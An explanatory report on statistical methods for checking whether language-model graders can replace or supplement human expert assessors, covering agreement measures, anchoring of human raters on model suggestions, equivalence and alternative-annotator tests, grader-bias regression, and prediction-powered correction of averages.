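Human-ceiling agreement, proposed by He and colleagues, summarizes a model's agreement with people in one number. A model gets 0 if it does no better than a random scorer who knows only how common each score is, and 1 if it agrees with individual people as well as they agree with one another. Items on which people agree closely count for more. In the scores for explaining why, for example, the disputed half of the commit messages gets only 17% of the weight. This is sensible for ranking models, but an item gets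 no weight if people's scores for it differ at least as much as random scores would, so a model could score it in any way without affecting its result. Anyone interested in the disputed items has to look at them separately.

Very low human agreement can also make a model look better than it is. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers hardly agreed on which physics essays were better. Their marks averaged 66, with a standard deviation of 6. Models given only a mark scheme averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 10. When the models also had five marked examples, their average rose to 64 and their standard deviation fell to 4. This looks like a large improvement, but according to the paper, a model can match the usual range of marks without learning to tell good essays from bad ones.

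Low agreement is also hard to interpret when the standard is this unreliable. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.2, a model whose scores perfectly matched the true quality of every essay would still correlate with either marker at only √0.2, or about 0.45, so adding markers per essay would help far more than improving the model.

### When nobody can check the answer

A university can send a disputed exam score to a second panel that reads the student's full answer, but many risk estimates have no known correct value to check them against. For example, nobody can observe the probability that an attacker with access to a certain AI model would succeed in writing malware, so analysts usually ask experts. The standard procedure is the Delphi method, in which experts independently give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views, and revise their estimates. A three-round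 study typically takes three to four months.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced everyone in this process with language models. Each panel had five copies of one model, either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, playing different specialists such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy wrote the summaries.

The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.87 to 0.95.

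Some of that success took little expertise. On BountyBench, which covers ten agents and three types of task, guessing the average for the type of task gave a correlation of 0.79, and the panels reached about 0.82 even with all the names hidden. Cybench is better evidence because the correlation there was around zero or below when the panels saw only anonymous numbers, and rose above 0.85 once they knew which agents and benchmark the numbers came from. But Cybench has only 16 agents, so a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.95.

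Lorenz and Fritz say these tests are necessary conditions, not proof. The tests can rule out a bad panel, because one that ignored the evidence or couldn't predict known results would not deserve trust on harder questions. Passing them is much weaker evidence about malware, because a real attack also depends on how attackers organise themselves and how defenders respond, and benchmarks measure neither. The correlation can also be high even if every estimate is too high, which would be a serious fault in a probability.

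They also compared the models with two human panels from an earlier study. Both panels had estimated an attacker's chance of success at five levels of AI capability, given that the chance without AI was 25%.

| Panels compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Human panel A and human panel B | 16.6 percentage points |
| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 points |

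Both models came closer to panel A than panel B did, which is encouraging but depends on using panel A as the standard. Panel B's estimates were generally lower than panel A's, while Claude's were higher. If that was true at all five levels, Claude differed from panel B by about 29 points. GPT-5.1 must have differed from panel B by at least 11.6 points. If the earlier study had recruited only panel B, the same model estimates would have looked poor, and there is no way to find out which panel was closer to the truth.

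Agreement within a model panel is even less informative. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical forecasters, the estimates changed by an average of only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude. They conclude that the Delphi procedure matters more than the roles. Another explanation is that five copies of one model have mostly the same knowledge and make mostly the same mistakes, whatever roles they are given.

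Lorenz and Fritz suggest using model panels to extend a risk assessment to less critical questions that experts would never have time for, and this is where the panels are most useful. The same caution applies to the misuse risk of biological tools, because the experts' rating of that risk is also an estimate. Agreement with the rating shows that a model can reproduce expert opinion, which is valuable, but the opinion may be wrong.

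### What happens when assessors see the model's score first?

In LLM-assisted scoring, the expert's score is no longer an independent standard, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see, an effect called anchoring. Suppose an assessor working alone would agree with the model on a share p of items, but accepts a share a of its suggestions without checking. Measured agreement is then:

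a + (1 − a)p

Suppose an assessor agrees with 70% of a model's suggested scores when checking them. If the assessor accepts half the suggestions without checking, measured agreement rises to 85%, even though the model is no better. We can't tell from the 85% alone how much of the agreement came from checking.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, with a list of 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt without help. Other groups of five labelled it after seeing GPT-4's suggestions in one of three layouts.

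| Measure | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| Suggested labels chosen by all five | 8% | 28 to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the majority's labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's suggestions were the same in both columns, so its higher score came entirely from the change in the human labels. Llama 3.1's score rose just as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the human labelers saw its own suggestions.

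Some of the change may be real improvement, since a person choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits. But the suggestions didn't save time, and they also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unassisted groups found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while assisted groups found 19.

When several assessors see the same suggestion (second row of the table), they agree more with one another as well as with the model. Comparing model-human agreement with the human-human baseline therefore no longer reveals that the suggestion influenced the scores.

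Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may be easier to sway than experts, but teachers can be swayed too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so teachers could work out the correct grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the 5, and half that an AI had.

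When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too generous, the errors were larger, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, but the label made no clear difference. The teachers seem to have taken the AI's strictness as a sign of competence.

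Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial that includes teachers with no AI support, which should help to separate that error from the error teachers make on their own. The trial was due to finish in July 2026.

The design of the scoring form also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for companies' carbon emissions against tables in the companies' reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure after flagging an error. A form that requires a written reason only when an assessor changes the model's score could easily have the same effect. Requiring a reason for every score, changed or not, would remove the incentive to agree.

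Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference in that experiment, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. Among the Greek teachers, harsh AI grades also seemed to have the most influence on those most confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. The staff who volunteer to try an AI scoring tool may therefore be the least suited to checking it.

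The simplest protection is to have assessors record their own score before they see the model's. If that takes too long for every item, a project can hide the model's score on a random tenth of the items. If assessors then agree with the model on 95% of the scores they can see and 80% of the hidden ones, the project should report 80% as the model's agreement with experts. A blinded panel like the one in the history-taking study can then decide who was right where the assessors and the model disagreed.

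## What must a model show before it replaces a human assessor?

Suppose a model's essay marks agree with the teachers' at a weighted kappa of 0.62, while the teachers agree with one another at 0.75. The model passes if the school requires a kappa of 0.60, but fails if it has to agree with the teachers as well as they agree among themselves. If the school cares mainly about wrong pass-or-fail grades, it can't decide from either kappa, because neither is calculated using the pass mark. The people running a project should choose their rule before they see the results, since afterwards they can usually find one that the model passes.

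### Why not just set a minimum?

A fixed minimum for agreement takes little work to apply, because it needs only one human assessor per item. It also prevents a model from passing just because it matches weak assessors. If experts agree with one another at only 0.30, a model that agrees with them at 0.30 still fails a minimum of 0.70.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no universal standard and that the right value can differ between datasets.

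Results from other projects are a poor guide to what to expect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, collected 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Weighted kappas, recorded for 38 of the studies, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and were mostly above 0.30. Correlations, recorded for another 22, ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. The correlations are probably higher partly because they ignore differences in harshness between raters.

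Agreement varied widely even within single studies, depending on the prompt, the model and the trait. Li and colleagues did not calculate an overall average because some studies reported dozens of values and others only their best one. Most of the models are also old, with 32 studies using GPT-4 and 22 using GPT-3.5. The low values are therefore little evidence about current models, but the spread is a good reason not to rely on a result from someone else's essays.

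Some projects use a looser minimum, such as scores within one point of the expert's. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well AI agents respond to computer break-ins, model judges came within a point of a security expert on 98% of 60 checkpoints. Such agreement is weaker evidence on a short scale. On a scale of 0 to 2, for example, a judge that gave everything a 1 would always be within a point. The study also used only one expert, so it couldn't compare the models' agreement with the expert to agreement between experts.

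### When the experts disagree too

Using the human-human baseline as the standard avoids having to choose a fixed threshold, and it seems fairer on criteria that people find hard. Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) used this standard in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* when they switched to model-only scoring. They recruited 188 people to work on group tasks with AI teammates and collected 373 conversations. Two experts rated some of these conversations from 1 to 4 on conflict resolution and project management, or noted that there was too little evidence to score.

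Gemini 3.0 rated every turn in a conversation 20 times, and a regression trained on the experts' ratings converted the model's ratings into a score for the whole conversation. Kappas between experts ranged from 0.45 to 0.64, and kappas between the model and the experts were similar. After that, the researchers mostly used the model's scores alone.

Both experts rated only about a quarter of the conversations, roughly 93. A kappa from that many conversations is uncertain by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so values described as "similar" could differ considerably. The researchers set no limit in advance on how much worse the model could be.

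The switch was still reasonable for the next step, comparing average results between different ways of running the conversations. Random errors largely cancel in such averages, and the human ratings gave similar results. A school grading each student on conflict resolution would need much better evidence. When two experts reach a kappa of only 0.45, a model that does as well as either of them will also often be wrong about individual students.

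Globerson and colleagues had stronger evidence from a separate creativity test taken by 280 students. They used 100 submissions to improve the prompt and the rubrics, and the other 180 to measure agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for single items, and the correlation for total scores was 0.88. But a model that marked every student too harshly could still reach that correlation.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

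A small sample can easily miss a large difference between model and expert scores, so researchers are wrong when they sometimes find no significant difference and conclude that the two are interchangeable. Suppose a model scores 20 essays an average of 3 points higher than a teacher does on a scale of 0 to 100, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10. The 95% interval for the average difference is −1.7 to 7.7. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but the model's scores could still be 7 points too high on average.

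In equivalence testing, the team first sets a margin, δ, the smallest average difference between model and human scores that would matter. The test then starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least that large, rather than the usual assumption that it is zero. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard procedure for rejecting this assumption, which uses two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the model is too generous by δ or more on average, and the other that it is too harsh by δ or more. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

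With a margin of 3 points, the model fails on the 20 essays because the 90% interval for the average difference runs from −0.9 to 6.9. If 200 essays showed an average difference of 1 point with the same spread, the interval would be −0.2 to 2.2 and the model would pass.

Two sets of scores can pass an equivalence test even when they probably differ. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated the output of two AI systems on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the average difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but falls just inside the margin of 0.25. The scores would have failed with a margin of 0.20, which is why a team has to set the margin before it sees the data.

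Researchers justify their margins in different ways. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than the typical difference between annotators. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) also used 0.2 standard deviations, partly because a margin of 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. However, the sample size a study can manage does not determine how large an error a project can tolerate.

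If the model and the assessor truly have the same average, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of s, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly:

n = 8.6 × (s/δ)²

With s at 10 points, a margin of 3 points takes about 95 items and a margin of 1.5 points takes about 380.

A failed equivalence test does not prove a difference. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared four models and an expert panel as evaluators of simulated counselling. Only 4 of 150 comparisons between evaluators showed equivalence. The others may reflect real differences, or the study may have had too few conversations to tell whether the evaluators were equivalent.

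These tests also concern averages, so with enough essays a model can pass despite large errors, as long as they cancel out. A test of whether a model can replace an assessor must therefore also measure agreement on each item.

### Leaving out one assessor at a time

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues designed for this purpose, compares the model with each assessor in turn. At least three assessors score the same random sample of items. The researchers set one assessor aside, say Ann, and check for each item whether her score or the model's is closer to the other assessors' scores. If Ben and Carla both give an essay a 4, Ann gives it a 3 and the model gives it a 4, the model is closer. If Ann and the model are equally close, the item counts for both.

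Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model is at least as close as Ann, and ρ_Ann the share on which Ann is at least as close as the model. The model beats Ann if the data show, beyond what chance would explain, that:

ρ_model > ρ_Ann − ε

Here ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the assessors are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Researchers test the inequality for each assessor with a paired t-test, correcting for making several related comparisons. The model passes if its winning rate, the share of assessors it beats, is at least 0.5.

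The table shows an invented example with 100 essays and an allowance of 0.2.

| Assessor left out | Model closer | Assessor closer | Tied | ρ_model | ρ_assessor | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | 30 | 40 | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Ben | 38 | 25 | 37 | 75% | 62% | Yes |
| Carla | 22 | 38 | 40 | 62% | 78% | No |

The model beats two of the three assessors, so its winning rate is 0.67 and it passes. Carla leads it by 16 points, which is within the allowance of 20, but 100 essays are too few to be confident that the true gap is below 20. With an allowance of 10 points, the model would beat only Ben and would fail. To compare models, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average of ρ_model, which is 69% here.

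The test needs at least 30 items for the t-test to be reliable. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, while an allowance of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. If only one expert is available, researchers can recruit less qualified people and test whether the model matches the expert more closely than they do.

This takes a modest amount of work and is much fairer than comparing a model with an average. But a model can pass without being as good as the assessors. With 1,000 essays and an allowance of 0.2, it would pass even if it were closer on 23% of the essays and each assessor were closer on 37%.

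Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the size of the allowance. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest a larger allowance when the model would replace experts, who cost more to hire. But mistakes often do the most harm in the work experts are hired for, which is an argument for a smaller allowance. Calderon and colleagues do accept the harm from mistakes as a reason to choose a different value.

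Rare categories are a more serious weakness. Suppose three experts all rate the same 5 of 100 tools red, and a model rates none red. Whichever expert is left out, the model ties on 95 tools and loses on 5. This 5-point gap is well within the allowance, so the model has a winning rate of 100% despite missing every dangerous tool.

Something similar happened when Calderon and colleagues tested models on news summaries. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the source. A small Mistral model also gave mostly 5s and passed the test on that criterion, although its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12 over all four criteria. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare scores more weight, and anyone looking for dangerous tools should use it.

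Weak assessors can make the test too easy to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the assessors agreed with one another.

### Do newer models pass more often?

Calderon and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6. It used a new test that does not require the same people to score every item.

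The new test draws many random samples from the scored items. For each item in a sample, it takes three human scores, replaces one of them with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the swap. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may rise by at most a tenth. If alpha among the human scores is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so alpha may fall to 0.56. The model passes if the rise stays within that limit in at least 95% of the samples.

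An earlier test in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also replaces a person with a model, but it checks for equivalence in both directions, so it can reject a model for raising agreement. That makes little sense if the aim is to find the score that assessors share.

Because alpha corrects for chance, the new test would catch the model that never rates a tool red. The three experts have an alpha of 1, which leaves no allowance, and replacing one of them with the model lowers alpha to 0.48.

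About 100 items are often enough here too. In simulations with that many items, the test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

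On 20 real datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95 (47%) when each model used its best of up to five prompting methods. Some of that increase may be luck, because the researchers chose the best method on the same items they used for the test.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method, far more than the small open models did. But results still depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. The human assessors on the loneliness dataset had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one of them with even the best model lowered it to 0.61. Newer models can replace a human assessor more often, but it isn't safe to assume that they can for any given task. These tests don't include the strongest models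 available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement among the human assessors (alpha) is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. Alpha is below 0.2 in at least five of their own datasets, so passing on those is weak evidence that a model can replace a human assessor.

A model can also pass overall while agreeing poorly with some assessors. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in each of 13 demographic groups. No test of this kind can detect mistakes that the model and the assessors share.

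### Estimating the grader's bias and the result together

A pass-or-fail test doesn't show what is wrong with a model that fails, or whether the model's errors would change a study's conclusions. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework fits one regression to all the scores, with separate terms for who gave each score and what the study is trying to measure.

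Suppose a researcher and a model both grade answers from two AI systems, A and B, on a scale of 1 to 10. The simplest version of the regression is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

φ is an underlying measure of how high a score an answer tends to receive, and the regression also estimates the values of φ that separate one score from the next. The grader term is +1 for the model and −1 for the researcher, so 2β₁ is the difference in generosity between them. The system term is +1 for A and −1 for B, so 2β₂ is A's lead over B. The analysis is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, this is particularly useful when data are noisy or scarce.

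A further term shows whether a grader favours one system. The average scores in this invented example show why it matters.

| Grader | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Model | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The model is a point harsher on average. This wouldn't affect the comparison if it were equally harsh to both systems, but it is much harsher to B, perhaps because A and the model come from the same developer. Someone who used only the model's scores would report a lead for A three times as large as the one the researcher found. The simple regression would average the two leads and hide the difference. Researchers can add similar terms to test whether a grader rewards long answers or treats particular questions differently.

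The framework can also separate consistent harshness from random disagreement. In one of the paper's simulated examples, alpha between the graders was below zero, but it was much higher after the analysis removed each grader's average harshness. A model that disagrees in this way is worth keeping, because a correction can remove most of the disagreement.

Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a grader's bias as negligible if the whole range of plausible values for it lies inside a narrow band around zero. This is the Bayesian counterpart of an equivalence test. The band is commonly set at ±0.18 on the regression's scale. A bias of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of reaching a given score to about 54%. The band is only a convention, and a project with many items near a cut-off may need a narrower one.

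All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works rather than how biased real graders are. The method also needs enough human scores to compare with the model's. With only a few, the range of plausible values for the bias will be too wide to support a decision. But if a research team already plans to have people score some of the items, the method takes little extra work and is more informative than a single kappa.

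### How much error can the decision tolerate?

The remaining standard is based on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an institute scores 100 safety policies from 0 to 100, with about one policy per point near the pass mark, and can accept three wrong decisions. The earlier approximation for cut-offs then limits the model's mean absolute error near the pass mark to about 3 points. This limit is easier to defend than a kappa of 0.70 because it follows from what the scores are for.

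RAND's comparison of grading methods shows how much the answer can vary between tasks. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of instructing a model to grade open-ended answers. The simplest, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, did best overall. The table shows the average error against expert scores, as a share of the scale. The weaker models in the third column were Prometheus, an open model built for grading, and GPT-4.1 nano on the last task.

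| Task | GPT-4.1 | Weaker model | Nonexpert people |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 28.6% | 15.9% |
| Whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request | 9.8% | 34.6% | – |
| Biology answers | 12.0% | – | 18.7% |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | 12.9% | – |

The report's headline result is that the simple method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the weaker models on the last task and the chatbot task. The remaining error matters more when deciding whether a model can replace an assessor. An error of 3.8% would give the institute about four wrong decisions in 100 policies, which is close to its limit, and an error of 13.4% would give it about 13.

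The people in the last column were three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants with little training in biology. Beating them is a reason to use a model instead of nonexperts, as Dev and colleagues recommend, but it does not show that a model can replace an expert.

The biology comparison also shows why a non-significant result needs careful interpretation. In the most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 1.5 points lower than the nonexperts', but the difference was not significant. The published standard error implies a 90% interval from about 5 points better to 2 points worse, which would support a claim that the model is at most 2 points worse than nonexperts. However, the analysis treats 288 scores as independent when they cover only 48 answers, so the true interval is probably wider.

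More elaborate prompts often made the same model much worse. When GPT-4.1 graded the chatbot responses, its error rose from 9.8% to 43.6% with a rubric that a model had rewritten, and to 46.9% with a prompt that software had optimised on artificial examples. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt used, and a team that changes the prompt needs to test again. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind current ones. Newer models may have smaller errors and be less sensitive to the prompt, but the study can't show by how much.

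Judging a model by its effect on decisions has drawbacks too. The institute would have to check the model again for each new pass mark. The method also depends heavily on the experts' scores being correct near the pass mark, where the experts are most likely to disagree about the outcome.

It can also take more items than the other tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a model's pass-or-fail decisions are wrong, a school would need a random sample of at least 59 essays with no wrong decisions. It would need at least 93 essays if one decision was wrong, and 124 if two were.

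## How can a small set of expert scores correct a large set of model scores?

A model that is too unreliable to replace an assessor can still save a lot of expert time if a project mainly needs averages, such as the average risk score of 1,000 software tools. Experts score a random sample, and the project uses the differences between their scores and the model's to correct the model's average for the whole set. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this method its current name and extended it to medians, regressions and other statistics. For a simple average, it is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long used.

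### Adding the average difference

The corrected average is:

Average of f over N items + average of (y − f) over n items

Here f is the model's score and y is the expert's. N is the number of items that only the model scored, and n is the number in the random sample that both scored. The standard error is:

√(s_f²/N + s_d²/n)

In this formula, s_f is the standard deviation of the model's scores and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between the expert's and the model's scores.

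Suppose a model scores 1,000 tools from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.40 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The model and the experts both score another 100 tools, taken at random from the same list. The experts score these an average of 0.25 points lower than the model, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected average is 3.40 − 0.25, or 3.15, with a standard error of √(1.0²/1,000 + 0.8²/100), or 0.086. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, their 100 scores alone would give a standard error of 0.11. Without the model, the experts would have to score about 164 tools to reach 0.086.

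Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 expert scores. Having the model score 10,000 tools instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error only to 0.081.

A team could also subtract 0.25 from each of the model's 1,000 scores and treat the results as expert scores. The average would again be 3.15, but the standard error would come out as 0.032, which is far too small because it leaves out the uncertainty about the 0.25.

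The method corrects averages and shares, but not the score of a single tool. After the team subtracts 0.25 from a tool's score, that score is still typically off by 0.8 points.

The sample also has to be random. Suppose the model scores weak tools 0.5 points too high and strong tools correctly, and half the tools are weak. A random sample gives the right correction of 0.25, which lowers the average from 3.40 to 3.15. If the experts choose only tools that look suspicious, and these are all weak, the corrected average falls to 2.90. If they choose only well-known strong tools, it stays at 3.40. Scoring more tools chosen the same way would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Arawjo calls random sampling "not optional" for this reason. The sample must also exclude items that the team used to develop the prompt.

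### When the correction makes the estimate worse

The simple correction helps only if the model's scores correlate fairly well with the experts'. Otherwise, the differences vary more than the experts' scores do, and the team would do better to ignore the model. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, reduced this problem by giving the model's scores an adjustable weight, λ:

Average of y over n items + λ × (average of f over N items − average of f over n items)

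Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 gives the average of the expert scores alone. The table uses the same numbers of tools and the same standard deviations as before, and assumes the team knows the best value of λ. The expert scores alone have a standard error of 0.110.

| Correlation between model and experts | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, best weight | Expert scores needed for the same precision without the model |
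|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 379 |
| 0.71 (the example) | 0.086 | 0.081 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 129 |
| 0.3 | 0.128 | 0.105 | 109 |
| 0 | 0.152 | 0.110 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.3, even the best weight makes 100 expert scores worth only 109.

In practice, the team has to estimate the weight from the same few expert scores. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the claim in *PPI++* of intervals that "always improve on classical intervals" holds only for large samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between model and expert scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert scores. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 expert scores and 0.10 with 100, which most projects easily meet.

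Intervals that are too narrow are a bigger concern. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that 95% intervals based on 20 labels contained the true average only 87% of the time. A team can largely avoid this by estimating the weight on half of the expert scores, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves.

Arawjo suggests aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and dropping the model's scores if the square is below 0.2. Arawjo also asks for at least 30 expert scores in each group being compared. These are sensible minimums, but the gain at that level is modest. With 30 expert scores and 300 model scores per group, and a squared correlation of 0.4, the model scores help about as much as 17 more expert scores would.

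### A false difference between essay topics

Arawjo shows what the correction can prevent, using 860 real essays written by students learning English on four topics. Trained raters had scored every essay from 1 to 5, and their averages for the four topics were nearly the same, from 3.06 to 3.15. Arawjo then had six models from different providers score the essays and averaged their scores.

On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average score had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores. Analysing the models' scores directly, as many researchers would with this "substantial" agreement, gives a p-value of 0.0002 for a difference between topics, while the human scores for all 860 essays give 0.47. The false difference came mainly from the models scoring essays about being busy 0.15 points too high. With the correction, the p-value was 0.31.

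Across 300 random samples of 30 essays per topic, the corrected analysis produced a false difference 3.7% of the time. The uncorrected analysis produced one every time, because it used the human scores only to calculate kappa. But analysing the 30 human scores per topic without any model scores also produced a false difference 3.7% of the time. Adding the model scores improved precision by as much as increasing the number of human scores per topic from 30 to about 47.

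*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also applies the method to search results, on a public benchmark and in a live test of a commercial product. In search evaluation, people judge single documents, but quality is measured for each search. Expert scoring has a similar mismatch when experts score individual criteria and the project reports totals. The simplest solution is to calculate the expert total and the model total for each item and use the difference between them.

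### How to sample more heavily near a cut-off

Random sampling does not require every item to have the same chance of selection. A project can review more items near a cut-off, as long as it selects at random within each group and gives each group its proper weight afterwards:

Estimated average = Σ (N_h/N) × ȳ_h

Here N_h is the number of items in group h, N is the number in the whole set, and ȳ_h is the average expert score in the sample from that group. The same weights work for the differences between expert and model scores.

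Suppose 200 of 1,000 policies are near the pass mark, and experts review 60 of those and 40 of the other 800. The model scores policies 0.6 points too high near the mark and 0.1 points too high elsewhere. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 policies gives an average bias of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.20 points. An unweighted average of the 100 reviews would give 0.40, twice the true figure.

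The gain can be much larger for a rare class. In the earlier example of 1,000 tools, 50 were truly red, and the model flagged 45 of those and 48 others. If experts can review 200 tools, how well they can estimate the number of red ones depends heavily on which 200 they choose.

| Tools the experts review | Standard error of the estimated number of red tools |
|---|---|
| A random 200, using expert scores alone | 14 |
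| A random 200, with the simple correction | 14 |
| All 93 flagged tools and a random 107 of the others | 6 |

The simple correction doesn't help here because the model makes 53 errors, slightly more than the number of red tools. If experts review every flag, they correct 48 of those errors, leaving only the five missed tools to estimate.

This estimate is uncertain because a sample of 107 unflagged tools will contain no red ones about half the time, and each red one found represents 8.5 tools. Even if the experts find none, the model could have missed as many as 23. Reporting only the 45 red tools found would hide that uncertainty.

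### Correcting a share with known error rates

For yes-or-no scores, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula that uses the model's error rates:

True share = (p − F) / (S − F)

The model flags a share p of all items, a share S of those that deserve a flag, and a share F of those that do not. In the example, p is 9.3%, S is 90% and F is 5%, so the true share is about 5%. A high flagged share can also mean very little. If a model flags 30% of the full set and 30% of harmless items, the formula gives a corrected share of zero.

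The main advantage of this formula is that it works even if red tools are overrepresented in the expert-scored set, as long as the error rates are the same as in the full set. If half of the expert-scored tools were red, the simple correction would put the true share at 11.8%, while this formula would still give 5%. The formula therefore suits a project that adds known red tools to measure detection.

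The estimate is very sensitive to small errors in F when a class is rare. If F were 7% instead of 5%, the estimated share would fall from 5% to 2.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten expert labels of each kind, then dividing the rest according to which error rate contributes more uncertainty. In this example, that would mean about 14 harmless tools for every red one. This division is best for estimating the share, but measuring how many dangerous tools the model misses requires far more red ones.

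### Is a more elaborate method worth it?

A simpler approach often does as well as a correction formula. The team sorts the items by the model's score, divides them into ten groups, and randomly selects the same share of each group for experts to score. It then takes a weighted average of the expert scores. The model's scores determine which items the experts see but don't enter the average.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, and on 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. People had already judged every item, so the researchers could give each method a quarter of the judgements and compare its estimate with the full result. Without the ten groups, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering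 systems. With the groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because grouping had already used most of the information in the model's scores.

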